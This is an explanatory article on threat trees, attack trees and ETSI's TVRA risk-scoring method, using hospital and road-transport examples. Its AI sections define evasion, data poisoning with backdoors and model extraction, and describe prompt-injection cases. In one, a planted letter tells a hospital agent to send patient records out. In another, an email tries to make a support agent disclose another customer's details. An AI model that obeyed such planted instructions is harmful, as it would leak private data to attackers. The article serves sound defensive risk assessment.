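# Attack trees and threat trees in security standards and in AI risk assessment

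## Threat trees, attack trees and the terms they use

Threat trees and attack trees are diagrams that security analysts draw to work out how a system can come to harm. They look much alike, since both branch downwards from a single entry at the top. A threat tree is a classification in which each entry is a kind of the entry above it, whereas an attack tree breaks one attacker's goal down into the steps, or the alternative routes, that would achieve it. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which writes technical standards for communications networks, has included a threat tree in its method for analysing security risks since 2006. Attack trees derive from an engineering technique of the early 1960s. Analysts now use both on systems that contain AI.

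### One shape, two meanings

Three entries from ETSI's *Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2025) show how a threat tree reads:

- Threat
  - Manipulation
    - Forgery

Forgery is a kind of manipulation, and manipulation is a kind of threat. The lines between them don't show an order of events, because someone who forges a message has already manipulated something.

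An attack tree needs an attacker who wants something in particular. Suppose an outsider wants to read the patient records of a hospital whose database accepts staff logins only from inside its own network:

- Read the patient records
  - Get a staff login
  - Get onto the hospital's network

Getting a login is a step towards reading records, not a kind of reading them. The goal is an AND node because the attacker needs both steps. It would be an OR node, which requires only one of the entries beneath it, if the attacker could either steal a backup disk or break into the database. Steps that the analyst does not break down further are the leaves of the tree.

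An analyst can calculate the cost of an attack from the attack tree, but not from the classification. If an attacker needs both a login, which costs €400, and a way onto the network, which costs €1,000, reading the records costs €1,400. If the hospital makes logins harder to get and their price rises to €3,000, the total rises to €4,000. In the classification, forging a prescription and forging a software update both count as forgery, though their costs may be very different. An analyst could invent an average cost for each kind of manipulation and pick the lowest, but the result would not describe an attack on any actual system.

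Someone who mistakes a threat tree for an attack tree may also conclude that defending a system against every entry leaves an attacker no way in. Someone who makes the opposite mistake may assume that an attack tree covers every kind of attack, when it covers only those its makers thought of. In *Attack Trees* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else to add what is missing, over several months if need be, but concedes that the analyst may still have forgotten an attack.

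Even careful writers mix the two relations. ETSI's threat tree places masquerade, in which one entity pretends to be another, alongside unauthorized access and forgery, but ETSI also remarks that masquerade may be a basis for either of them. That remark describes a sequence of steps, such as pretending to be a nurse and then opening the records, which a classification can't show.

The literature on attack trees is no more consistent. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 ways of diagramming attacks and defences, and notes that a line between two entries may stand for cause and consequence, specialisation or something else. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) finds that the standard description of an attack tree leaves the relation between entries open, so analysts use goals,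 events or objects as entries. One of its examples, a published tree about an industrial control system, has "Database" and "Workstation" under "Incorrect estimates to customers", although a database is neither a step towards an incorrect estimate nor a kind of incorrect estimate.

This mistake is easiest to make at OR nodes. In Schneier's best-known example, the goal is to open a safe, and one alternative is to cut it open. Cutting is a way of opening the safe, and in plain English it is also a kind of opening. AND nodes are less ambiguous because each child is only one part of achieving the goal, not a kind of it.

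### From missile safety to computer security

The oldest relative of the attack tree is the fault tree. An engineer puts an unwanted event at the top, such as the accidental launch of a missile, and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. H. Watson of Bell Laboratories and A. Mearns developed the technique for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of its Minuteman missiles. Ericson (1999) dates this work to about 1961 in his slides on the method's history. Boeing, which later applied fault trees to the same missile, gives 1962.

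Thirty years passed before anyone published the equivalent for deliberate attacks. Kordy and colleagues trace the family back to Weiss, who introduced "threat logic trees" in 1991. His example was an intruder trying to obtain administrator privileges on a UNIX computer. Weiss also gave a simple procedure for assigning values to the leaves and combining them up to the root. Amoroso described what he called threat trees in his 1994 book *Fundamentals of Computer Security Technology*. According to *Attack Tree Origins*, a page by Amenaza, which sells attack-tree software, Amoroso first met the idea on a project with co-workers from the defence and intelligence communities. Some of the early history may therefore never have been published openly.

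The leaves of a fault tree are usually accidents, such as a valve sticking, while the leaves of an attack tree are actions that somebody chooses. Because an attacker can compare routes and pick one, cost and skill are natural values for an attack tree.

The usual citations may not identify the first use of the name "attack tree". Kordy and colleagues credit the name to *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998), by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, including Schneier. But the abstract of a patent that Schneier applied for on 23 December 1996 also uses the phrase, so the name may be almost two years older. Most people cite Schneier's article in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, which came out in December 1999. The survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) describes Weiss's formalism as exactly the same as attack trees and adds that it went largely unnoticed until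 Schneier's article. Oliveira and colleagues still date the introduction of attack trees to 1999.

Because of this history, "threat tree" does not reliably indicate what a diagram contains. Weiss's and Amoroso's trees break down a goal, so they are attack trees under another name. Kordy and colleagues group threat trees, threat logic trees, cyber threat trees and some fault trees under attack trees, and report that researchers disagree about whether these are all essentially the same.

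ETSI's threat tree has a different origin. In the early 2000s, ETSI ran a project called TIPHON, meant to make telephone calls work across both the internet and the older telephone networks. ETSI's *TIPHON Release 4; Service Independent requirements definition; Threat Analysis* (2001) examined the dangers to that system and assessed the risks, partly following guidelines ETSI had issued in 1996. The first document numbered TS 102 165-1, ETSI's *Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 1* (2003), was also an analysis of TIPHON. It listed and briefly defined seven threats, from masquerade to denial of service, but did not arrange them in a tree.

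ETSI's *Method and proforma for Threat, Risk, Vulnerability Analysis* (2006) introduced the general method in December 2006, replacing the earlier text under the same number. It kept the seven definitions almost word for word, but grouped them under four headings and added a drawing labelled "Threat tree". ETSI printed the same drawing in February 2025, including the misspelt entry "InfornationLoss". A classification can stay fixed for eighteen years if its categories are broad enough to include new cases, but an attack tree could hardly do so, because the values on its leaves change whenever an attack becomes easier.

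The 2025 version of the standard lists no work on attack trees or fault trees in its references or bibliography. The standard builds instead on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. The two kinds of tree seem to have developed largely independently.

### Assets, weaknesses and threats

Oliveira and colleagues point out that attack trees have no symbol for the thing under attack or for the flaw that lets the attacker in. ETSI's Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA) method has terms for both, and its central terms build on one another.

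An **asset** is anything of value to the organisation. ETSI includes physical, human and logical assets (information). In the hospital, these would include the server, the clerk who resets passwords and the patient records.

A **weakness** is a point where something could attack an asset. The analyst starts by assuming that every asset has weaknesses, then checks. A **threat** is the potential cause of an incident that may harm the system or the organisation. A **vulnerability** is a weakness together with at least one threat that can exploit it. Everyday usage blurs this distinction, but it matters because the same weakness can be a vulnerability in one setting and not in another. If the records system accepts four-letter passwords, that is a weakness wherever the machine is. It is a vulnerability if the machine is on the open internet, where strangers can keep trying passwords, but it may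 not be one if the machine is isolated in a locked room, until someone connects it to a network.

**Threat agent** is the least consistently defined of these terms. The list of definitions in the 2025 version defines it as an entity that can act adversely on an asset, which could be a thief, a disgruntled employee or a virus. A later note in the same document defines it as a specific means of carrying out a threat. The sample form in the 2006 version uses the second meaning and lists "overload of communication" as a threat agent, where most readers would expect the person or program causing the overload. The first meaning is more useful, since an analyst also needs to ask what the attacker can afford and how much risk they will take.

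ETSI's account of where the effort goes shows why the second meaning came into use. ETSI argues that threats fall into a small set of easily identified operations, while the means of carrying them out are many and varied, take the most time to identify and are the primary source of the risk. A threat tree covers the operations, and an attack tree sets out the means step by step.

**Risk** is the potential that a threat will exploit an asset's vulnerabilities and cause harm. ETSI rates it as the product of the likelihood of an attack and its impact. A **countermeasure** protects against a threat and reduces the risk. The designer may remove the weakness by redesigning the asset, for example by having the database refuse short passwords. If that is impossible, the designer can "harden" the system by adding features that mask the weakness or put it out of reach. But an added feature such as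 a firewall (a device that filters network traffic) is itself an asset and may have vulnerabilities, and ETSI warns that a system can accumulate so many protective parts that nobody can protect it adequately.

Harm, in this vocabulary, means that the system fails one of its security objectives. Security specialists usually name three, often under the initials CIA:

- **Confidentiality**: only people with authorisation can get at the information.
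- **Integrity**: the information, and the methods that process it, stay accurate and complete.
- **Availability**: authorised users can reach and use the system when they need it.

An outsider who reads the hospital's records breaches confidentiality, one who changes a patient's blood group breaches integrity, and one who locks the doctors out of the records breaches availability. ETSI adds authenticity, which concerns whether people are who they claim to be and messages are genuine, and accountability, which concerns whether someone can be held responsible for what they did. It places both under an "expanded interpretation" of availability, but gives each its own column when it matches threats to objectives.

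### Terms from AI

AI systems bring assets and attacks that the telephone engineers of 2003 did not consider. In **training**, a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is a **trained model**. ETSI treats the dataset of examples as a significant asset in its own right because it shapes what the model does. ETSI adds that, unlike with older software, testers cannot always expect one correct output for a given input, which makes small changes by an attacker harder to spot.

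In **evasion**, the attacker crafts an input that makes an unmodified model give the wrong answer. ETSI's example is a malware author who alters a file until a security product built on machine learning classifies it as harmless. In **data poisoning**, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The model may misbehave generally, or it may have a backdoor and perform normally until it receives an input that the attacker has chosen. **Model extraction** means stealing a model, or building a close copy of it from its answers.

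These three names classify attacks, but the attacks can also be steps in a single larger one. ETSI notes that access to a model, or to an approximation of it, makes many evasion and poisoning attacks possible, so an attacker may first steal a copy (extraction). An attack tree with a successful evasion as its goal might therefore place extraction below evasion, while a classification would list the two side by side.

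A language model is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A **language-model agent** is a program in which such a model chooses actions, such as searching files, sending messages or running code, and carries them out through other software. This sense of "agent" is unrelated to "threat agent", although a language-model agent can become a threat agent if an attacker uses it. **Prompt injection** means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. For example, if the hospital had an agent that sorted incoming letters and could look up patient records, an attacker could send a letter containing a line that tells the agent to send the records to an outside address. If the agent followed that instruction, the attacker would need neither a staff login nor network access, because the agent already has both.

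## How the ETSI threat tree is built

The ETSI threat tree has only ten boxes. In the February 2025 version of its standard, ETSI arranges them like this:

- Threat
  - Interception
  - Manipulation
    - Masquerade
    - Forgery
    - Unauthorised access
    - Information corruption
    - Information loss
  - Repudiation
  - Denial of service

The threat tree drawing and its definitions take up about two of the standard's 58 pages. Most of the rest describes how to list what a system contains, find where it is weak and decide what to do about it.

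### What the entries mean

The definitions below are ETSI's, with examples from the hospital whose patient records an outsider wants to read.

- **Interception**: someone monitors communication without authorisation, for instance by tapping the line between a ward and the records database.
- **Masquerade**, also known as spoofing: one entity pretends to be another, as when an outsider logs in as a nurse.
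- **Forgery**: an entity makes up information and claims that it came from someone else, or that it went to someone else. A prescription that no doctor wrote is an example.
- **Unauthorised access**: an entity gets at data in violation of the security policy in force. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's test results does this even with a valid login.
- **Information corruption** and **information loss**: these share one definition, which covers unauthorised deletion, insertion, modification, reordering, replay or delay of data. Someone who records a genuine order for a drug and sends it a second time is replaying it.
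- **Repudiation**: someone who took part in an exchange later denies it. A doctor might deny having ordered a dose.
- **Denial of service**: an entity fails to do its job or stops others from doing theirs. An attacker might flood the server with requests until the doctors can't open any records.

The written list and the drawing differ slightly. The list includes eavesdropping as a subclass of interception, but the drawing shows nothing under interception. The list also combines loss and corruption in one entry, while the drawing has a box for each.

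### Which objectives each threat endangers

ETSI follows the drawing with a table that matches threats to the security objectives they endanger:

| Threat | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Authenticity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interception | Yes | | | | |
| Masquerade | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Forgery | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unauthorised access | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
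| Information corruption or loss | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Repudiation | | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Denial of service | | | Yes | | |

An analyst can read the table in either direction. A hospital that mainly wants to keep its records secret can read down the confidentiality column and find interception, unauthorised access and masquerade. An analyst who has found a way to forge messages can read along the forgery row and find four kinds of harm to check for. ETSI doesn't explain the individual marks, and some aren't obvious. For example, forgery might endanger availability if someone forged an instruction to shut the server down.

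The table also shows an awkward placement in the tree. ETSI classes unauthorised access as manipulation, yet it threatens confidentiality, and the clerk who reads a neighbour's test results hasn't manipulated anything. Reading without permission seems to belong under interception. In the 2006 edition's version of the table, ETSI labelled the confidentiality mark for eavesdropping "on the line" and the one for unauthorised access "within a system". Interception therefore probably meant listening to a message in transit, a natural category for people who designed telephone networks, so reading stored data had to go elsewhere. By the 2011 edition, ETSI had removed the labels but still classed unauthorised access as manipulation.

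Denial of service is hard to classify for a different reason. ETSI notes that it could count as a kind of manipulation, but gives it a separate box because it can combine elements of all the groups and because it is so common. For example, an attacker might eavesdrop to learn an administrator's name (interception), pose as the administrator (masquerade) and then switch the server off (denial of service). The second reason is practical, since how common a threat is doesn't determine its type. The separate box helps ensure that analysts don't overlook a frequent threat. This suits a checklist, but it makes the four groups overlap, so adding up the attacks in each group can count the same attack more than once.

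### The model around the tree

Every line in the tree means "is a kind of". ETSI also provides a model of how an attack causes harm, whose lines have several meanings: a system is made up of assets, an asset may have weaknesses, a threat agent carries out a threat, and exploiting a vulnerability may lead to an **unwanted incident**, such as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

For the hospital, one path through the model might look like this:

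- **Asset**: the patient records
- **Weakness**: the database accepts four-letter passwords
- **Threat**: unauthorised access
- **Threat agent**: an outsider with a program that guesses passwords
- **Unwanted incident**: the outsider reads the records

Only the threat comes from the tree. The analyst has to find the rest by studying the hospital.

The tree is a classification, so it has no AND or OR nodes and no numbers. The analyst instead assigns risk to the link between a vulnerability and an asset, rating one vulnerability at a time. A guessable password might be a critical risk for the patient records and a minor one for the canteen menu, even though both threats fall under "unauthorised access" in the tree.

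An analyst can use the tree to come up with questions. ETSI doesn't prescribe a method, but an obvious one is to take each asset in turn and go through the eight entries that have nothing beneath them. With three assets (the server, the patient records and the clerk who resets passwords), that makes 24 questions. Many will have uninteresting answers, but one is whether somebody could forge a message to the clerk, which an analyst thinking only about software might never have asked. The answer depends on how the clerk checks who is asking, which the tree doesn't cover.

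### The method, step by step

ETSI designed the method mainly for systems that are not yet in production, when a designer can still remove a weakness cheaply. The analyst first decides where the system ends and its environment begins. There are no strict rules for this, but the boundary usually runs through interfaces, and human users usually fall outside it. The **attack surface** consists of the user interfaces, protocol interfaces and reachable data paths that someone could attack. If it is too large to handle, the analyst may move parts of it into the environment, but only after showing that this does no harm there and that the environment has had a reasonable risk analysis of its own. For example, a hospital couldn't leave out the laboratory that sends it test results just because the laboratory's computers are complicated.

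The analyst next writes the objectives, which state broad aims. ETSI bans the words "shall" and "should" from them, since an objective is not yet a requirement. One example is "Ensure that only registered users can access the system." The analyst then turns the objectives into requirements, which are detailed enough to test. A requirement for this objective might be that users identify themselves with a username and password before doing anything else. An objective may need several requirements, some of which may also serve other objectives.

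The analyst then makes an inventory of the assets, recording which system each asset belongs to, how it relates to other assets and how much harm a successful attack on it would do. A relationship between two assets can also count as an asset. Versions up to ETSI (2022) also explained how to find assets. The analyst followed a typical scenario through the equipment, people and information involved, then repeated this with other scenarios until no new assets turned up. The 2025 text instead refers the analyst to a separate set of security controls for listing hardware and software. That may suit an organisation that already keeps such lists, but the old procedure had the advantage of explicitly including people.

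After the inventory, the analyst identifies the weaknesses of each asset, the threats that could exploit them and the threat agents that could carry out those threats. The tree is most useful at this step. ETSI suggests separating the party that wants the attack from the party that performs it, because a criminal group may bribe an employee to do the work. It also asks the analyst to work out "all possible attacks", though no list of categories can guarantee that every attack is found.

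The analyst then uses scoring tables to rate the risk from each vulnerability, and chooses countermeasures for the highest risks first. ETSI asks the analyst to state which threat each countermeasure addresses and which objective it protects. In its example, encryption addresses the threat of interception and protects confidentiality. This is the method's most direct use of the tree, since the threat is one of the tree's entries. If several countermeasures would work, the analyst compares their costs and benefits, then writes detailed requirements for the chosen ones.

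A countermeasure changes the system, so the analyst must repeat the process. If the hospital encrypts its records, for example, it must also protect the encryption keys from theft or deletion. The analyst stops when no further countermeasure is available or the remaining risk is acceptable. Changes outside the system, such as a new kind of attack, also require a review. ETSI warns that a system's owners should be careful about publishing the finished analysis, because a list of every weakness is useful to attackers.

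### The form

ETSI supplies a blank form, or "pro forma", for recording the analysis. It has five parts:

- **Security environment**: assumptions, assets, threat agents, threats and, optionally, security policies
- **Security objectives**: for the asset and for its environment
- **Security requirements**: what the asset must do, and how much assurance buyers need that it does it
- **Application notes**, which are optional
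- **Rationale**: why these requirements answer these threats

Most rows have space for a short description and a reference to the full text. The layout resembles that of a protection profile, the document in which Common Criteria users state what they need from a type of product. ETSI intends analysts to reuse parts of the analysis in a protection profile.

The form has no row for weaknesses, vulnerabilities, likelihood or risk, and the ratings go into a separate spreadsheet. A completed form could therefore list "patient records" as an asset and "forgery" as a threat without showing whether anyone could forge a record. The analyst has to make that connection in the rationale, which may be only a reference to another document. Security policies are also optional, which is odd because unauthorised access means access that violates a policy, and without a policy the analyst can't tell whether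 the curious clerk has done anything wrong.

The form is easy to fill in incorrectly. ETSI's partly completed sample from 2006, for a telephone number lookup system, lists "Confidentiality" under threats, although confidentiality is an objective. The sample in ETSI (2017) has "Integrity" there as well. The 2025 version leaves the threat rows of its sample blank.

### An example from road transport

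TR 102 893 is a longer example of the method. In it, ETSI analysed radio links between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment. These links carry warnings about things such as roadworks, approaching ambulances and cars braking hard ahead. ETSI published the first edition, *Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA)*, in 2010 and the second in March 2017.

ETSI considers only radio communication at 5.9 GHz and examines the vehicle unit and the roadside unit separately. It assumes that fixed connections to the rest of the network are secure and that every unit can judge whether the information it receives is correct. The second assumption is strong, because sending false warnings is one of the most obvious ways to misuse such a system. One proposed countermeasure, testing incoming messages for plausibility, would provide part of the ability that ETSI assumes units already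 have.

Seven of the 16 objectives concern confidentiality. One is that outsiders should not be able to work out a driver's route by analysing the vehicle's radio traffic. ETSI turns this objective into a requirement that a vehicle be able to use several identifiers with no detectable link between them. A matching countermeasure, one of 22, is a pseudonym that nobody can connect to the driver or the vehicle.

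The requirements cover the single objective on availability less well. The objective is that malicious activity should not stop authorised users from using the services, but the only requirement attached to it is that a unit be able to detect "easily recognizable" denial-of-service attacks. A unit could meet that requirement and still go out of action, either because the attack was unfamiliar or because detecting an attack doesn't stop it. The proposed countermeasures go further, and include sending repeated messages less often and switching between radio frequencies.

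In the analysis, ETSI groups the general threats by the objective they endanger, beginning with availability and integrity, in effect following the columns of the objectives table. The threat tree would instead group them under interception, manipulation, repudiation and denial of service. This is only one analysis, but it comes from the organisation that drew the tree, and it suggests that analysts can apply the method without relying much on the drawing.

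Other organisations have to check whether the analysis's scope fits their own systems. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, published an evaluation of the ETSI analysis in October 2018. According to Austroads' *Connected and Automated Vehicles* page, the agencies were interested in systems that also use mobile phone networks, which the 5.9 GHz analysis leaves out. ETSI has continued to produce analyses for particular features. Its *Feature specific Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2026) covers a test mode for vehicles on the road and protection against quantum computers.

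### What has changed since 2006

ETSI has kept the same drawing but now applies it to a wider range of systems. In 2006 it presented the four groups as a classification of threats in telecommunications, and described such threats as "fairly restricted". By 2017 the groups covered threats in information and communications technology (ICT) generally, and in 2025 ETSI stated that the threats to all ICT systems fall into a small set. It does not explain why categories drawn up for telecommunications should be enough for all ICT systems.

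ETSI's list of threat types also differed from the drawing until 2025. Another passage in the 2006 edition lists four types: interception, manipulation, repudiation of sending and repudiation of receiving. It omits denial of service, which has a box in the drawing. In 2011 ETSI added denial of service to the list but still gave the total as four instead of five. The 2022 edition gives the correct total, and in 2025 ETSI removed the remaining difference by merging the two kinds of repudiation. The note explaining why denial of service has its own box first appeared in 2017.

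The objectives table changed more. The 2006 version had four objectives, and in 2011 ETSI added authenticity as a fifth. At the same time it altered five of the existing marks:

- Masquerade and unauthorised access no longer endangered availability.
- Loss or corruption of information no longer endangered accountability.
- Forgery now endangered availability.
- Repudiation now endangered integrity.

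The change history lists only new steps and "minor editorial changes" to that part of the standard. In 2006, the table would have prompted an analyst using it as a checklist to ask whether an impostor could put the system out of action. Since 2011 it has no longer prompted that question, although an outsider logged in as an administrator can still switch off a server.

The method has also grown, from seven numbered steps in the 2006 edition to ten in 2011. The 2006 edition started with the objectives. The 2011 edition put the definition of the scope first and added a cost-benefit comparison and a final step for detailed requirements. According to the change history, these additions came from experience with analyses of telecommunications and transport systems. The 2025 edition no longer numbers the steps, after a revision to clarify that analysts need not follow them in order. It also replaces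 the "target of evaluation", a Common Criteria term for the product under examination, with the somewhat wider idea of the attack surface. In December 2025 ETSI added a separate third part to the series, *Vulnerability Assessment extension for TVRA* (2025).

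## How the ETSI method rates a threat

ETSI rates the risk from a vulnerability by multiplying the likelihood of an attack by its impact, each scored from 1 to 3. Impact requires one judgement and one adjustment, but likelihood takes more work to rate because it depends on how difficult the attack is and how capable and motivated the attacker is.

For example, a company might use a language-model agent to answer customers' support emails and look up their accounts. An attacker could email the agent a prompt injection to try to make it reply with another customer's details. ETSI publishes no score for this attack, so the ratings below are estimates.

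### How hard the attack is

ETSI measures difficulty by **attack potential**, which it takes from Common Criteria. Evaluators in that scheme use the score to decide whether a product can withstand an attacker of a given strength. The evaluation method in Common Criteria (2022) has five factors, and the analyst adds up the points for each. ETSI uses the Common Criteria values, except that the 999 is its own:

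| Factor | Points | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none 999 | 0 |
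| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **4** |

The attacker may need up to a week to find wording that works. A proficient person knows the security behaviour of this type of product, while an expert also knows the underlying techniques and can devise new attacks. Developers share "restricted" knowledge under a non-disclosure agreement, and only a few individuals have "critical" knowledge. The email attack requires neither kind of knowledge. Anyone can write to the assistant, and an ordinary computer is enough.

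A low total means an easy attack. ETSI sorts the totals into five vulnerability ratings: Basic (0 to 9), Enhanced-basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond high (above 24). The support assistant's rating is Basic because an attacker with basic means can succeed. It doesn't mean that the vulnerability is small.

Adding the points together fixes how much each factor counts relative to the others. Moving from layman to proficient adds three points, and so does extending the work from two months to three. Common Criteria recognises that attackers can trade one factor for another, for instance by using expertise to save time, but states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The bands are also uneven. Totals can reach 57, excluding the special value of 999, but everything from 25 upwards falls into the same band.

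Analysts also have to decide whether to count the work of discovering the vulnerability. According to JIL's guidance for evaluators, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, version 3.1 of Common Criteria stopped distinguishing between identifying a vulnerability and exploiting it. ETSI counts both in the time factor, but tells the analyst to consider what happens once the vulnerability is public and later attackers can skip the discovery. If somebody posted an email text that works for the attack online, the time would fall to under a day and the total to 3, or to 0 if a layman could copy the text.

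The score can be open to doubt even in a simple case. Common Criteria gives the example of a system with numeric passcodes of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. The terminal locks after six failures, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can try one code a minute and needs about 42 hours on average. The published total is 1, but the example describes access as "easy". If that word has the same meaning as in the scoring table, it adds a point and the total should be 2. The example also rates the attack below Basic, although the table rates every total from 0 to 9 as Basic. Neither discrepancy changes the practical conclusion, because the passcode is far too weak either way.

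### How capable and keen the attacker is

ETSI next combines the attacker's motivation and capability into a **threat level**:

| Capability | Very low motivation (indifferent) | Low (curious) | Medium (interested) | High (committed) | Very high (focused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low |
| Little | Negligible | Negligible | Low | Low | Moderate |
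| Limited | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Severe |
| Significant | Low | Low | Severe | Severe | Critical |
| Formidable | Low | Moderate | Severe | Critical | Critical |

The labels describe how attackers behave. A curious attacker may take an opportunity that comes up, but the risk of prosecution can be enough to deter them. An interested attacker tries often, and the law is unlikely to deter them. Suppose the support assistant's attacker is a small-time fraudster with modest resources who wants account details to sell. Their medium motivation and limited capability give a threat level of Moderate.

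This is the least certain part of the calculation. Common Criteria warns that, except at the two extremes, it is difficult to get from motivation to a probability of attack. ETSI agrees that no probabilistic method exists, and offers the table for cases where the analyst has the resources to find out how motivated the attackers are. It does not explain what to do in the other cases. (For fully automated attacks, including those that use AI, it suggests that motivation can default to very high.)

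### From likelihood to risk

The vulnerability rating and the threat level together give the likelihood. ETSI uses five labels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but only three values, because the two lowest labels both count as 1 and the two highest both count as 3:

| Vulnerability rating | Negligible threat | Low | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (0–9) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
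| Enhanced-basic (10–13) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate (14–19) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| High (20–24) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Beyond high (over 24) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A Basic vulnerability and a Moderate threat make the attack on the support assistant "very likely", so its likelihood is 3.

Impact is 1 if the possible damage is low, 2 if the threat affects the interests of providers or subscribers and they can't ignore it, and 3 if it threatens a basis of the business. The analyst then adds 1 if the attacker repeats the attack moderately often, or 2 if the repetition is heavy, as when thousands of machines flood a server with requests, up to a maximum impact of 3. A company whose business depends on keeping customers' details private might rate the leak at 3 from the start, so its score would be the same whether the attacker sent one email or ten thousand.

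Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the risk and its class:

| | Impact 1 | Impact 2 | Impact 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 3** | 3, major | 6, critical | 9, critical |
| **Likelihood 2** | 2, minor | 4, major | 6, critical |
| **Likelihood 1** | 1, minor | 2, minor | 3, major |

The support assistant scores 3 × 3 = 9, the highest possible. Critical risks have top priority for countermeasures, major risks need serious handling, and minor risks have no primary need for countermeasures.

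That result does not depend on how motivated the company's fraudsters are, which is the least certain estimate. Any Basic vulnerability has a likelihood of at least 2, so at impact 3 the risk is 6 or 9, and both are critical. Motivation matters more for attacks of medium difficulty.

ETSI's descriptions of the risk classes do not fit every combination of likelihood and impact. ETSI describes a major risk as likely to occur but unlikely to be fatal, but a major risk with a score of 3 can also be an unlikely attack with severe consequences. Even an attack with no known technical means has a likelihood of 1, so it counts as a major risk if its impact is 3.

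### Where the thresholds fall

A one-point change in an attack's score can move the risk into a different class. Suppose an attack on a hospital's records system takes an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) and requires restricted documentation (3). Unlimited access and standard equipment add no points, so the total is 13, which is rated Enhanced-basic. At a Moderate threat level, the likelihood is 3. Multiplying this by an impact of 2 gives a risk of 6, which is critical.

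If the attacker also needs a few hours at a terminal inside the building, access becomes "easy" instead of unlimited, which adds a point and brings the total to 14. That is in the Moderate band, so the likelihood drops to 2 and the risk to 4, which is major. Two analysts who disagreed only about whether the attacker needs those hours would give the hospital different priorities.

Common Criteria lets evaluators choose a value between two listed ones when a factor is close to a boundary, which makes the cutoffs a little less sharp, but the drop-down menus in ETSI's spreadsheet accept only the listed values.

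By contrast, a large improvement within a band may not change the risk score. If the company protects its support assistant with a filter that only an expert can get past, and only after two months of work, the total rises from 4 to 13, but the likelihood stays at 3 and the risk at 9. At 14 points the risk would fall to 6, which is still critical, and at 20 points it would fall to 3. No filter could make the risk minor, because a threat with impact 3 always has a risk of at least 3.

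The company would do better to reduce the impact, for example by letting the assistant open only the account of the person writing to it. If that lowered the impact to 1, the risk would be 3 without the filter, and 2 (minor) with a filter that brought the total to 14. ETSI regards impact as mostly fixed unless the system's design or purpose changes, which is another reason to do the analysis before the design is final.

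The method assigns a value of 999 to "no opportunity", which means that the attacker can't get enough access to carry out the attack, for instance because the attack takes two weeks and the hospital changes the key every week. The total is then Beyond high, but for a Critical threat the table still gives a likelihood of 2. With an impact of 3, the risk is 6, so an analyst who filled in the form mechanically would report a critical risk from an attack that can't succeed. Common Criteria avoids this by using a symbol instead of a number and treating the attack as not exploitable.

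### When time overrides the scores

The time factor works badly for slow-moving dangers. An attack that needs years of development gets the maximum of 19 points, which makes it look unlikely, even if replacing the defences would take just as long. ETSI therefore adapts a test from its earlier guidance on quantum computing. The analyst estimates four periods:

- **X**: how long the asset has to stay secure
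- **Y**: how long it will take to replace the current protection
- **T**: how long it will take to develop trust in the replacement
- **Z**: how long it will take to break the current protection

If X + Y + T > Z, the risk is critical and the point scores no longer apply.

The main case is conventional public-key encryption, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break using Shor's algorithm. An attacker can copy encrypted records today and wait for such a machine. Suppose a hospital's records have to stay secret for 30 years, replacement encryption would take 5 years to install and 3 years to become trusted, and the machine is 20 years away. The hospital will rely on the old encryption for another 8 years, and the last records it protects that way will have to stay secret for 30 years after that. The risk is critical now because those records need protection until 38 years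 from now, well after the machine is expected.

The ordinary scores would give a lower risk rating. More than six months of work (19), multiple experts (8) and bespoke equipment (7) add up to 34, so even against a Severe threat, the likelihood would be 1 and the risk 3.

With the same figures for Y, T and Z, a temporary internet address that needs protection for only a few minutes would pass the test, since 8 is less than 20. The analyst would then score it in the usual way. The accuracy of the result depends on the estimate of Z, which nobody can measure directly. An error in that estimate may not matter much for data with a long life. The hospital's records, for example, would still fail if Z were 35 years instead of 20.

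ETSI is less clear about how to record the exception. It requires the analyst to class the risk as critical, but also recommends scoring the time factor as though the attack were available from the first day. In the hospital's case, that lowers the total from 34 to 15, which gives a likelihood of 3 against a Severe threat. For an asset with an impact of 1, the risk would then be 3, which is major rather than critical. The requirement to class the risk as critical is stronger than the recommendation on scoring.

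The law can also override the score. ETSI gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. An organisation may have to encrypt personal data even if the analyst finds no viable attack, because it would face heavy financial penalties for a leak.

### Choosing between countermeasures

The ETSI method also uses the risk classes to compare countermeasures. The analyst counts the minor, major and critical risks before and after each countermeasure is applied. The analyst also rates the impact of the countermeasure's changes to standards, its implementation and its operation as 0 (none), 1 (low), 4 (medium) or 9 (unacceptable). Effects on regulatory compliance and market acceptance are rated from −9 to 9, since they can count for or against a countermeasure.

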